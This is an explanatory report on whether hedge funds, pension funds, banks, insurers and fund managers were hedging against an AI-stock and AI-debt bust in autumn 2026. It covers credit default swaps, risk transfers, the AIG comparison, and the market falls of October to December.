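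Some of this selling was probably involuntary. When shares fall, the leverage of a fund that borrowed to buy them rises. The fund in the example owns $130 million of shares, so a 10% fall costs it $13 million. If the value of its shorts doesn't change, its clients' $100 million shrinks to $87 million and its gross leverage rises from 200% to 215%. Its lenders or its own risk managers may then make it sell, even if its managers think the shares are now a bargain.

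Even after this selling, technology made up 23.5% of the holdings of Goldman's hedge fund clients, a larger share than during about 90% of the past five years. This is consistent with five days of selling having undone almost two years of buying, because rising prices also increase the value of a fund's holdings. Suppose a fund owned $100 million of AI shares at the end of 2024, bought $20 million more in 2025, and watched the original shares double. If it sold $20 million in October, it would have reversed its 2025 purchases but still have about $200 million in AI.

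### Were hedge funds betting on a crash?

The number of hedge funds shorting Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Meta also rose in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds increase short bets against Big Tech*. Tesla was the only one of the Magnificent Seven with fewer short sellers. The figures come from the research firm Data Insights, which studied the positions of more than 700 hedge funds.

| Company | Funds that owned it for every 100 that had shorted it, before | The same at the end of October |
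|---|---|---|
| AMD | 118 | 94 |
| CoreWeave | 60 | 53 |
| Apple | higher than 65 | 65 |

Hedge funds already had doubts about CoreWeave before its shares fell about 37% in October, as it had more short sellers than owners by then. AMD had switched from having more owners to having more short sellers. Apple's low figure has less to do with an AI bubble, because Apple has spent far less on data centers than the hyperscalers.

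Nvidia remained the chip stock hedge funds most commonly owned, followed by Broadcom. Hedge funds as a group still had net long positions in 70% of the companies in the PHLX index of chip shares.

Data Insights counts both hedgers and pure bettors as short sellers, so its report doesn't show how many funds expected the whole industry to crash. Widespread shorts alongside large holdings of Nvidia suggest that most didn't. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens* reports that in late November hedge funds became net bearish on momentum stocks, the shares that have recently risen the most, for the first time since April 2025. But AI shares had already been falling for weeks, so the funds were following the market rather than predicting it.

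### Pension funds spread their money out

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) manages $640 billion, more than any other US pension fund for public employees. In the first half of 2026, months before Jacobin's article, its direct holdings of the Magnificent Seven fell by 26%, according to calculations in 金融界's *美国最大公务员退休基金减持科技巨头 总仓位下降26%* (2026) based on the fund's filings.

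Anton Orlich, CalPERS' deputy chief investment officer, said the fund had spread a large, concentrated position in seven giant companies across hundreds of companies. CalPERS was also putting more of its money into private equity, which means buying stakes in companies that don't trade on an exchange. This was still risky, because private equity funds were having difficulty selling the companies they owned.

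Pension funds in other countries had similar worries. A Financial Times survey that 金融界 summarized on October 5 named three with a smaller share of their money in US companies than a global share index would give them:

- Australian Retirement Trust, with about $260 billion
- La Caisse in Canada, with $388 billion
- People's Pension in Britain, with about £45 billion

Several of the funds said they weren't rejecting AI as an investment. They were concerned that a global index, which is supposed to spread money across countries and industries, increasingly depended on a few companies with the same plan. *Pensionsjättar minskar exponeringen mot USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report on the same survey, also mentions unease about high valuations after years of good returns.

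Holding a smaller proportion of US shares than the index does offers only modest protection. Suppose US companies make up 70% of a global index, and a pension fund puts 65% of its share portfolio into them. If US shares fall 40% and others don't change, an investor who copied the index loses 28% and the pension fund loses 26%.

The School Employees Retirement System of Ohio, which has more than $20 billion, had voiced concern but had not cut its exposure. In October it planned to review its whole portfolio to see how much depended on AI, according to Sina's *担忧集中度风险，大型养老金计划减持AI投资* (2026). That is a sensible first step, because a fund can be exposed to AI through less obvious holdings, such as private loans to data center developers or shares in power companies.

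Ehsan (2026) reports in *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI* that, by a nonprofit's count, US state pension funds together still held at least $578 billion in AI shares in early November. Teachers' and firefighters' pensions remained heavily exposed, even if they had sold some shares earlier.

### How a bank passes on the risk of a loan it keeps

JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Bank of America were among the biggest financial backers of data centers in August 2026. Crosman (2026) reports in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* that opposition from local residents wasn't slowing the banks down but had made them reconsider how they managed the risks.

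EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reports that in late November JPMorgan and Citigroup were looking for investors to take on part of the risk of their AI loans. The Spanish bank BBVA was discussing a similar deal for about $547 million of data center loans. These are the clearest examples of hedging by named institutions, though none of the three had completed its deal.

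The arrangement is called a significant risk transfer, or a synthetic risk transfer. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

1. A bank chooses $1 billion of its data center loans. It keeps them, and the borrowers go on paying it as before.
2. Outside investors agree to absorb the first $100 million of losses. They pay the bank that amount at the start, so it doesn't have to chase them for it later.
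3. The bank pays the investors $11 million a year for taking the risk.
4. When a borrower defaults, the bank deducts its loss from the investors' $100 million.
5. If losses go above $100 million, the bank bears the rest. If they don't, the investors get back whatever is left when the deal ends.

The proportions are realistic. Investors typically cover 5% to 15% of the loans and can earn more than 10% a year, according to *Santander and Goldman Sachs Are Preparing New Significant Risk Transfer Deals* (2026).

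Banks do this largely because of regulation. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can survive losses. If the rules require $80 million of capital for the $1 billion of loans, the requirement might fall to $16 million once investors agree to take the first losses, because the bank's remaining risk is much smaller. The other $64 million can support $800 million of new loans.

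According to EconoTimes, JPMorgan and Citigroup wanted to make room for more AI lending, not to leave the market. A bank that uses its spare capital for more AI loans can end up with more to lose than before. The table assumes that the new loans do as badly as the old ones and leaves out interest and fees.

| Share of the loans' value lost | Bank's loss with no deal | Bank's loss with the deal | Bank's loss with the deal and $800 million of new AI loans |
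|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | zero | $16 million |
| 10% | $100 million | zero | $80 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $100 million | $260 million |
| 30% | $300 million | $200 million | $440 million |

The bank that lends again is safer in a mild downturn but worse off once losses exceed 12.5%. A bank that expected a crash could use the same deal and not make the new loans. So the deal's purpose depends on what the bank does next, and these two banks had announced more lending.

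Risk transfers were also popular for loans that had little to do with AI. Santander was preparing one for about $8 billion of corporate loans, and HSBC was working on two that covered about $7 billion. Global sales of such deals were heading for a sixth record year in a row. Banks tend to tidy up their balance sheets toward the end of the year, so the AI deals are partly a routine banking practice applied to a new kind of loan.

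HSBC went further and sold a $300 million position in the financing of an Oracle data center for Stargate, a huge construction program for OpenAI, for about 85 cents on the dollar. It accepted a loss of about $45 million, although EconoTimes reports no default by the borrower. A bank would normally do that only if it thought the loan might lose more later or if it urgently wanted to use the money elsewhere. The sale is the best evidence for Jacobin's claim among the banks, but $300 million is small next to the hundreds of billions that AI companies borrowed in 2026.

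### What would it mean for insurers to pull back?

Jacobin's photo caption lists insurers among those who act as if the math behind AI doesn't add up. Whether an insurer's caution supports that claim depends on which part of its business the caution affects.

An insurer might refuse to cover a company for harm done by its AI systems, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. That would suggest the insurer expects expensive mistakes and lawsuits, which can happen whether or not AI shares are overpriced. It might also limit its cover for fire or storm damage at a very large data center, because a single accident could destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips, which are expensive to replace whether or not anyone profits from them.

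An insurer that stopped lending to data centers would be much better evidence of a bubble, because the insurer would be doubting that they could repay. Insurers invest premiums for years before they pay claims, and much of that money goes into bonds and loans. The BIS article of March 2026 noted that insurers had helped finance the boom this way.

### What did fund managers tell Bank of America?

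Every month Bank of America asks fund managers around the world what worries them and how they have invested. In November 2026, 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). It was the most common answer for the first time since the summer.

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| An AI bubble is the biggest risk | 23% | 34% |
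| A disorderly rise in bond yields is the biggest risk | 31–33% | 13% |
| Net share with more technology than their benchmark | 37% | 12% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The first two rows are linked because each manager can name only one biggest risk. Almost 20% of managers stopped naming bond yields and had to choose something else. If many of them had ranked an AI bubble second in October, it could have moved up to first place without anyone becoming more afraid of it.

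The third row is better evidence of a change, since it concerns what managers did with their clients' money. It is the percentage of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark index, minus the percentage who hold less. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that the drop from 37% to 12% was the biggest in 20 years. Among managers, 38% thought hyperscaler bonds were the most likely source of a credit crisis, while 30% named private credit. 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months.

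But the managers' cash holdings fell from 3.9% of their portfolios in October to 3.6% in November, a level Bank of America called "uber-low". Only 3% of the managers predicted a recession. They were apparently moving money from technology into other companies, which were doing well. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally rose about 5% in October, while chip shares fell about 16%.

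Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg, also says that managers had become more cautious about AI without giving up risky investments. An investor who feared that an AI crash would bring down the whole economy would want a lot of cash, or at least government bonds. In November most fund managers were still confident enough to stay in shares, and on balance they still held more technology than their benchmarks did.

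## Who sells the protection, and could the hedges fail?

When an investor buys protection against an AI crash, the seller agrees to pay if one comes. Hedging therefore shifts losses to the seller without reducing the total. It also exposes the buyer to counterparty risk, the risk that the seller can't pay.

That risk is greatest when the sellers have invested in AI themselves, because a crash would hurt them just as they had to pay out. Buyers of CDS are better protected against this than they were in 2008, but some of the largest promises to cover AI losses come from companies in the AI industry.

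### Who sells it?

Public data show how much CDS protection exists on each company, but not who sold it. Most of what outsiders know about the sellers comes from traders.

An investor who wants protection usually buys it from a large bank acting as a dealer. In December 2025, trading desks told IFR they had traded billions of dollars of swaps on AI companies within a few weeks. A dealer generally sells protection to one client, buys similar protection from another, and keeps the small difference in price, because it doesn't want to bet on whether Oracle will default.

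Much of the risk ends up with investors who think the protection is overpriced, such as hedge funds and funds that invest in corporate debt. On October 19, 2026, the price of protection on Oracle implied a 24% chance of default within five years. An investor who thought the true chance was 10% could sell $10 million of protection, expecting to collect about $1.5 million in premiums and pay out $600,000.

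JPMorgan has made it easier to buy or sell this protection. According to the Swiss wealth manager Syz Group, the bank offers a CDS basket on Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in units of $25 million, with $5 million on each company. If Oracle alone defaulted and its bonds kept 40% of their value, the seller of one unit would pay $3 million.

Many sellers of put options want steady income. They keep the premiums in most months and occasionally take a large loss. Whoever sold the $1.9 million of CoreWeave puts on October 14 stood to lose almost $96 million if the shares became worthless. Other sellers, perhaps including Duan Yongping, are happy to buy the shares at a lower price.

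Trading firms also sell puts, and usually short some of the shares to protect themselves. As the price falls, they have to short more. If many firms do this at once, they make the fall worse.

### Why a seller can run out of cash before anyone defaults

A lender who buys $10 million of Oracle's bonds needs about $10 million in cash. Someone who sells $10 million of protection takes on a similar risk but puts up only a deposit, called initial margin. At October's price the seller collects $322,000 a year, which would be a 32% return on a $1 million deposit.

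If Oracle's spread rises, the seller has to hand over more collateral (cash or safe securities) to cover its paper loss. The table shows how much, assuming a 40% recovery, a 4% interest rate and five years left on the contract.

| Oracle's spread in basis points | Seller's loss, before premiums received |
|---|---|
| 322 | zero |
| 450 | $0.5 million |
| 600 | $1.0 million |
| 1,090 (CoreWeave's level in October) | $2.3 million |
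| Oracle defaults | $6.0 million |

At 600 basis points the seller has lost as much as its whole deposit, even though Oracle is still paying its debts. The seller has to find another $1 million, usually within a day or so. If it raises the money by selling AI shares, it pushes down their price, and other investors may then face demands for cash too.

Now suppose the seller is a hedge fund, and a dealer has resold the protection to a pension fund. Oracle suddenly defaults when its spread is 600. The dealer owes the pension fund $6 million and holds $2 million of the hedge fund's money. If the hedge fund can't pay the other $4 million, the dealer loses it. The pension fund still gets its $6 million unless the dealer fails as well.

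Many hedge funds had little room for such losses in autumn 2026. Their leverage was at its highest since the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began collecting the data in 2013, especially among large funds, according to Now Finance's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Chinese-language report on the Fed's findings. That figure doesn't show how many of the funds had sold protection on AI companies.

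### How AIG ran out of cash

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, is the best-known example of a seller that couldn't pay. By the end of 2007 it had sold $527 billion of CDS protection. About $78 billion of that covered securities backed largely by mortgages, many of them made to borrowers with poor credit.

A dealer tries to balance what it sells with what it buys. AIG mostly just sold, because its managers thought it would never have to pay. Buyers trusted its AAA credit rating, the highest there is, and let it sell without a deposit. But many of the contracts required collateral later if the insured securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened:

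- In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked AIG for $1.8 billion.
- By September 12, 2008, AIG had handed over about $19 billion to buyers of its protection.
- On September 15 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, so buyers could demand billions more.
- On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake in the company.

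The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. The swaps weren't the only cause. Another part of AIG lost roughly $20 billion after it lent out securities and invested the cash it received in mortgage bonds.

AIG ran out of cash before most of the securities it had insured defaulted. The banks that had bought its protection got their money only because the government rescued AIG. The government eventually made a profit on the rescue, which suggests that AIG's shortage of cash was a bigger problem than its final losses.

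### What has changed since 2008?

Regulators have closed much of the gap in the rules that got AIG into trouble. Rules phased in between 2016 and 2022 require large firms to exchange collateral on derivatives they trade privately, and the largest must also post deposits. A high credit rating no longer exempts them. Firms also report their trades to databases that regulators can search, so a position like AIG's would be much harder to overlook.

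Another protection is central clearing. After two firms agree on a trade, a clearing house becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller. It collects deposits from both. If one fails, the clearing house covers the losses with that firm's deposit first, and then with some of its own money and a fund that all its members have paid into. Puts traded on US exchanges, such as those on CoreWeave, have this protection.

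US rules have required clearing for the main CDS indexes since 2013. Traders can choose whether to clear swaps on a single company, but a clearing house accepts only swaps on companies it has approved. The clearing house needs reliable daily prices to set the right deposit, so Oracle's long-established swaps are easier to clear than SpaceX's newer ones. A custom basket like JPMorgan's probably stays a direct contract between the bank and its client.

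Collateral also doesn't help much if a dealer asks for too little. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed after using swaps with several banks to make huge bets on a few shares. The banks together lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

### Protection sold from inside the AI industry

Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the OpenAI affiliate in Ohio works much like a CDS. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, a finance newsletter, explains that Nvidia must pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments without making them up. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years, so Nvidia's exposure is below $105 billion until the data center fills up. But the maximum is more than six times the total CDS protection outstanding on five leading AI companies in December 2025.

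Chipmakers also promise lenders that used chips will keep a certain value, according to 第一财经's account of the Fed's findings. This makes lenders more willing to finance new chips. In effect, the chipmakers are selling put options on their own products. For example, if a chipmaker guarantees that a customer's chips will be worth $2 billion in three years, but the lender has to seize them and can sell them for only $1.2 billion, the chipmaker pays the other $800 million.

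Both promises carry what traders call wrong-way risk, because the seller is likely to be in trouble when it has to pay. If AI labs fail and used chips become cheap, Nvidia will also be selling fewer new ones. Nvidia makes large profits and could probably absorb a single failure, but several at once would be harder. Investors in the banks' risk transfers, by contrast, hand over their money at the start.

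### Can hedging hurt the borrower?

Hedging can make borrowing more expensive for the company that investors are worried about. This could happen as follows:

1. Investors buy protection on a company. The dealer that sells it wants to offset the risk.
2. If few others will sell protection, the dealer shorts the company's bonds. Their price falls, so their yield rises.
3. When the company next borrows, lenders want at least the yield they could get on its existing bonds.
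4. The extra interest weakens the company, and more lenders want protection.

Other traders help keep CDS and bond prices in line. Suppose protection costs 3.2% a year, but the company's bonds yield only 2.5% more than government debt. A trader can sell the protection and short the bonds, earning about 0.7% a year. If the company defaults, the gain from the short roughly covers the loss on the protection. These trades push the bond yield up and the price of protection down until the gap closes.

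An extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of new bonds costs $100 million a year. Alphabet could easily afford that, but a neocloud that depends on new loans might have to cancel a data center.

Some evidence suggests that CDS trading harms borrowers in general. Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang found in 2014 that companies became more likely to be downgraded and to go bankrupt after trading in their CDS began, even after trying to account for such trading tending to start when a company is already getting riskier. The effect was stronger where more of the contracts excluded restructuring, as standard North American contracts do. A lender with such a contract may prefer a bankruptcy, which triggers a payout, to an agreement that keeps the company in business.

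For Oracle and CoreWeave, the evidence shows only that protection and borrowing became more expensive together. After Oracle published its results in December 2025, the extra yield on its debt rose by about 30 basis points on average, according to JPMorgan figures reported by Axios. The price of its CDS rose too, but bad news would raise both even if nobody hedged. Borrowing also affects the price of protection. The BIS article of March 2026 attributes the rise in hyperscalers' CDS spreads partly to the volume of debt they were selling.

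The amounts also make it unlikely that dealers' hedging had a strong effect on Oracle's bonds in 2025. Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt and $14.1 billion of protection outstanding. If contracts that cancel each other out made up the same share of that protection as they did of the whole CDS market in 2019, dealers had only about $2 billion left to hedge. The effect may have been larger by autumn 2026, when trading was far heavier.

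The price of protection could raise borrowing costs even if little of it trades. Manish Kabra, a strategist at Société Générale, calls CDS a key gauge of how investors feel about hyperscalers' financing, according to Huxiu's *AI债务风险担忧升温，投资者抢购CDS推动相关衍生品交易与利差创新高* (2026). A lender who sees Oracle's spread at a record may ask for more interest even if no dealer has shorted a bond.

But CDS can also make borrowing easier. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global told IFR that many banks were reportedly using them to hedge their loans to AI companies. A bank that is close to its limit for lending to Oracle can buy protection and then lend more. This may be why Oracle could still find plenty of lenders in December 2025, when its CDS prices were at their highest in almost 20 years.

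### How officials think an AI bust would spread

The BIS's *Progress and peril*, a chapter of its June 2026 annual report, gives the most detailed official account. It starts with hyperscalers cutting their spending on data centers because returns are disappointing. Their suppliers then lose revenue and struggle to repay their debts. The BIS is especially worried about the engineering and construction firms that build data centers, because many have weak finances.

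Falling share prices would spread the trouble to other borrowers. When a company's value falls, its assets exceed its debts by a smaller margin, so lenders see a higher chance of default. They may charge every company more, or stop lending to weaker ones. Households would also feel poorer and spend less. US shares make up about 64% of a leading global share index, so savers in other countries would lose money too.

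Private credit funds could make the shortage of loans worse. They have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. In June, some of their investors were already asking for their money back. If the funds had to cut their lending, many small and medium-sized companies unrelated to AI would lose a source of loans.

The comparison with 2008 is milder in the BIS report than in the press. The BIS names the 2008 crisis and March 2020, when the pandemic set off a rush for cash, as precedents for shares and corporate debt falling sharply together. It says a sharp fall caused by an AI bust or higher interest rates "has the potential to be similarly disruptive". The Next Web mentions only 2008. In March 2020 even US government bonds became hard to sell, but central banks calmed the markets within weeks and no large bank failed.

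Aldasoro and colleagues, also at the BIS, wrote in January 2026 that risks to financial stability from the AI boom "appear moderate", but companies have borrowed much more since then.

The Fed's latest Financial Stability Report, published on November 13, 2026, gives reasons for both views. In its survey of people in finance and related fields, 87% named AI as a major risk, up from 50% in the May edition. Some of them meant cyberattacks, so this isn't a count of people who expect a bust. The Fed also found that:

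- Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. (This is well above Morgan Stanley's estimate of $466 billion, perhaps because the Fed counts more kinds of debt.)
- Such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that companies outside finance issued in 2026, compared with less than 6% in 2023.
- The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI build-out, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This includes large technology firms and electric utilities, many of which could repay their loans even after an AI crash.
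- Banks had close to record levels of capital to absorb losses.

The Fed says large companies that support smaller ones through circular financing could absorb the smaller companies' losses and protect the rest of the financial system. But it says the large companies could also turn out to be much more exposed than their balance sheets show.

The report's most widely quoted number concerns that second possibility. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that seven companies have more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. These commitments have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, which was a little over $800 billion.

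Cape Fear Advisors points out that the $3 trillion is a maximum and counts a dollar due in 15 years the same as a dollar due tomorrow, so it isn't a forecast of losses. Most of it is the companies' own leases and orders, for which they will get buildings, chips and computing power. Guarantees for other companies make up only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion, and Nvidia's promise in Ohio could account for most of that. But a company's own long lease is still expensive if nobody needs the data center.

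### Is this like 2008?

The sums are much smaller than in 2008. Americans owed about $11 trillion on their homes that year, while the public debt tied to advanced computing was a little over $1.1 trillion in October 2026, according to 第一财经. The protection AIG had sold on mortgage-related securities alone was almost five times the $16 billion outstanding on five AI companies in December 2025. Even if that $16 billion had grown tenfold by autumn 2026, it would be less than a third of all the protection AIG had sold.

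The main borrowers are also stronger than those of 2008. Many households then could repay their mortgages only by selling or refinancing their homes, which required prices to keep rising. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can repay their debts with income from businesses that existed before the AI boom. The Fed notes that strong cash flows had reduced hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until 2026.

These are good reasons to think a repeat of AIG's failure is unlikely. They are less reassuring about CoreWeave, construction firms or the private credit funds that lend to them, because Alphabet has no duty to rescue them with its profits. A hyperscaler that cuts construction to protect its own finances could push them into default.

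As in 2008, investors don't know who would bear the losses. Banks stopped lending to each other that year partly because they couldn't tell which of them held bad mortgages. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that increasingly complex AI financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

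An investor with a sound hedge could still suffer in a panic like March 2020. Someone who planned to sell the protection at a profit, rather than wait for a default, would need a buyer when dealers were short of cash and unwilling to trade. Even if the firm that originally sold the protection could pay in five years, that wouldn't help an investor who needed the money that week.

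## What happened to AI shares and debt in autumn 2026?

AI shares were already falling when Jacobin published its article on October 23, 2026, and they fell further afterward. By December 4, the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record. The PHLX index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The cost of insuring several AI companies' debt against default had reached record highs.

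The table shows four of the worst days after the article.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Close | Main explanations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30 | −2.9% | 25,437 | Doubts about returns on AI spending, high interest rates |
| November 5 | −5.5% | 24,315 | The midterm elections, financing, returns |
| November 19 | −2.3% | | No single cause |
| December 4 | −2.4% | 24,187 | OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's late report |

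### The falls before the article

CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in one week in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). The company's managers said its $104 billion order backlog would cover its debts.

SoftBank, which had borrowed to invest in OpenAI, had lost half of its June peak value by October 22. That day the price of CoreWeave's debt fell again and a Korean neocloud's stock market listing flopped, as Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. Anyone who bought protection the next day did so after much of the bad news had come out.

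### October 29 and 30: Alphabet and Amazon report their spending

Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, their worst day on record. The company had told investors that it burned through more cash in the summer than in the spring, largely because of AI spending. A day later, Amazon reported that its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on property and equipment.

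Amazon was still profitable. Accountants deduct the cost of a data center from profit over the years it is in use, but deduct all of it from free cash flow when the company pays. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow, or sell assets or shares, which weakens the argument that hyperscalers can pay for AI from their older businesses.

Technology shares also fell on October 30 for reasons that had less to do with AI. Intel fell 28.6%, its worst drop since 1974, after a disappointing profit forecast that its chief executive linked to weak demand for personal computers. Nvidia fell only 4.2%, but it is so large that it pulled the S&P 500 down more than Intel did. Nearly as many shares in the index rose as fell, so investors were selling technology shares rather than shares in general.

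High interest rates were another reported cause, but the yield on 10-year US government debt had already fallen from more than 5.3% earlier in October to 4.93%. General interest rates therefore can't explain why AI companies' borrowing costs kept rising.

### November 5: the midterm elections

On November 5, the Nasdaq had its largest fall of the autumn. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost about $2.5 trillion in market value, according to KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*.

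Investors feared that Democrats would slow data center construction, and a Democratic victory in the Texas governor's race added to that fear. Voters had also rejected data centers in local ballots, and *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links those votes to the sell-off. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data center capacity the US was expected to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The Reuters article also mentions worries about financing and returns.

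Nvidia fell 9% during the day, CoreWeave 12% and AMD 15%. Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, three smaller companies that build or run data centers, each fell more than 14%.

The reaction makes sense for chipmakers, which sell less if companies build fewer data centers. It is less obvious for neoclouds, because if new construction stops, existing data centers face less competition and can charge higher rents. But investors had valued neoclouds largely for their future growth, and a neocloud can't collect rent on a half-finished data center it has borrowed to build.

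CoreWeave's shares recovered some of their losses on November 11. The company forecast revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026, far more than analysts had expected, and its shares jumped 20%, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave dissipa temores sobre IA com perspectivas otimistas e ações saltam 20%* (2026).

### Nvidia loses its chief executive and gets him back

Nvidia's shares fell for a different reason in mid-November. On November 12 the company announced that Jensen Huang had resigned, after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The shares opened more than 14% lower that morning, then recovered about half of the loss (Tangermann, *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, 2026). Over the week they fell 12.75%, while the S&P 500 and Nasdaq rose (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*, 2026).

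The next broad sell-off came on November 19, when shares in more than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell. CBS News' *Stocks plunge as investors take cover amid growing uncertainty* (2026) reports that analysts saw no single cause, only continuing concern about the market's dependence on AI. Unlike on October 30, the selling also reached most other industries.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as CEO on November 23, apparently at President Trump's request (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The shares rose about 31% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value (Hilotin, 2026, *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*). Demand for AI chips can't have changed that much in a day, so a large part of Nvidia's earlier fall probably reflected concern about who ran the company. The fall is therefore poor evidence that investors had lost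 faith in AI.

### December 4: OpenAI misses its target

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target. Customers had shown little enthusiasm for its latest model, GPT-6.2, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

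If OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion, its monthly sales would no longer be growing. Its quarterly revenue would still be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because sales were lower at the start of that quarter. OpenAI needs rapid growth to cover its losses, and its suppliers need it to grow too. Shares of Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

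Nvidia fell 7.8% the same day because it was about to miss the deadline for its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It then confirmed the delay and disclosed a serious weakness in its controls over financial reporting. It said senior managers hadn't set the right tone or reported their relationships as its code of conduct required, according to National Business Daily's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), a Chinese-language market report. Such a weakness gives investors less reason to trust Nvidia's published figures, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

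The PHLX chip index fell 6.4%, while shares in Anthropic, which had listed in November, rose more than 4% to a record high. Investors may have thought that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic. If they had concluded that nobody would pay for AI, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too.

The US also lost 6,000 jobs in November, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that traders reduced their bets on interest rate rises in 2027. They still thought a rise at the Federal Reserve's December meeting was about 95% likely.

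### What happened to the price of default protection?

Protection against default became more expensive in November, especially for CoreWeave. The most detailed figures come from Cailian Press' *AI债务风险骤升* (2026), a Chinese-language report on record CDS prices just before Thanksgiving. The table compares these figures with the October spreads, again assuming that lenders recover 40% after a default.

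| Company | October spread in basis points | Late November spread | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,090 (about October 20) | 1,534 (high on November 25) | 60%, then 72% |
| Oracle | 322 (October 19) | 356 (November 24) | 24%, then 26% |
| Nvidia | 101 (high for the month) | 143 (November 24) | 8%, then 11% |

CoreWeave's spread rose by as much as 209 basis points on November 25, its biggest daily rise on record. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ*, puts that day's record at only 1,314. A higher figure for that day implies that the spread started the day at about 1,325, so the difference may come from the time of day or the data provider.

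The cost of protection on debt from Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and Nvidia also hit records on November 25. Nvidia's shares had soared two days earlier, so Huang's return helped shareholders much more than lenders. Also on November 25, S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia's AA credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade, because the board's reversal had raised doubts about its independence and its oversight of managers. The agency said it might lower the rating by one step within 90 days. A one-step cut would still leave Nvidia among the safest corporate borrowers.

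The main index tracking the price of insuring investment-grade American companies' debt against default reached its highest level since March 31. It had barely moved in mid-October, when AI spreads jumped, so its later rise probably meant that some of the worry had spread to other borrowers. But the index was no higher than it had been in the spring, far from the level of a general credit crisis.

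CoreWeave, Oracle and Nvidia hadn't defaulted by November 25, because investors were still trading ordinary protection on their debt.

### Could AI companies still borrow?

Strong companies could still borrow, but weaker ones had to pay much more or find money elsewhere. CoreWeave's bond due in 2032 pays 9.625% interest on its face value, but its yield had risen above 16% by November 6, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). At that yield, the bond would trade at roughly 77 cents on the dollar. A new $1 billion bond at 16% would cost CoreWeave $160 million a year in interest, compared with $96 million at 9.625%.

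CoreWeave responded by ruling out new unsecured debt for now, as Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets if the borrower fails, so they usually charge higher interest than lenders who can seize chips or buildings. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue had just risen 168% from a year earlier, to $3.66 billion, but one analyst called the company "a structurally challenged business."

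Analysts told Burns in October that heavily indebted neoclouds had other ways to raise money. One of the most important was Nvidia's support, which became less certain in November. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called neoclouds "increasingly important" but said the company would take "a very strong look" at customers it helps with financing, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). CoreWeave's shares rose 9% in after-hours trading, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

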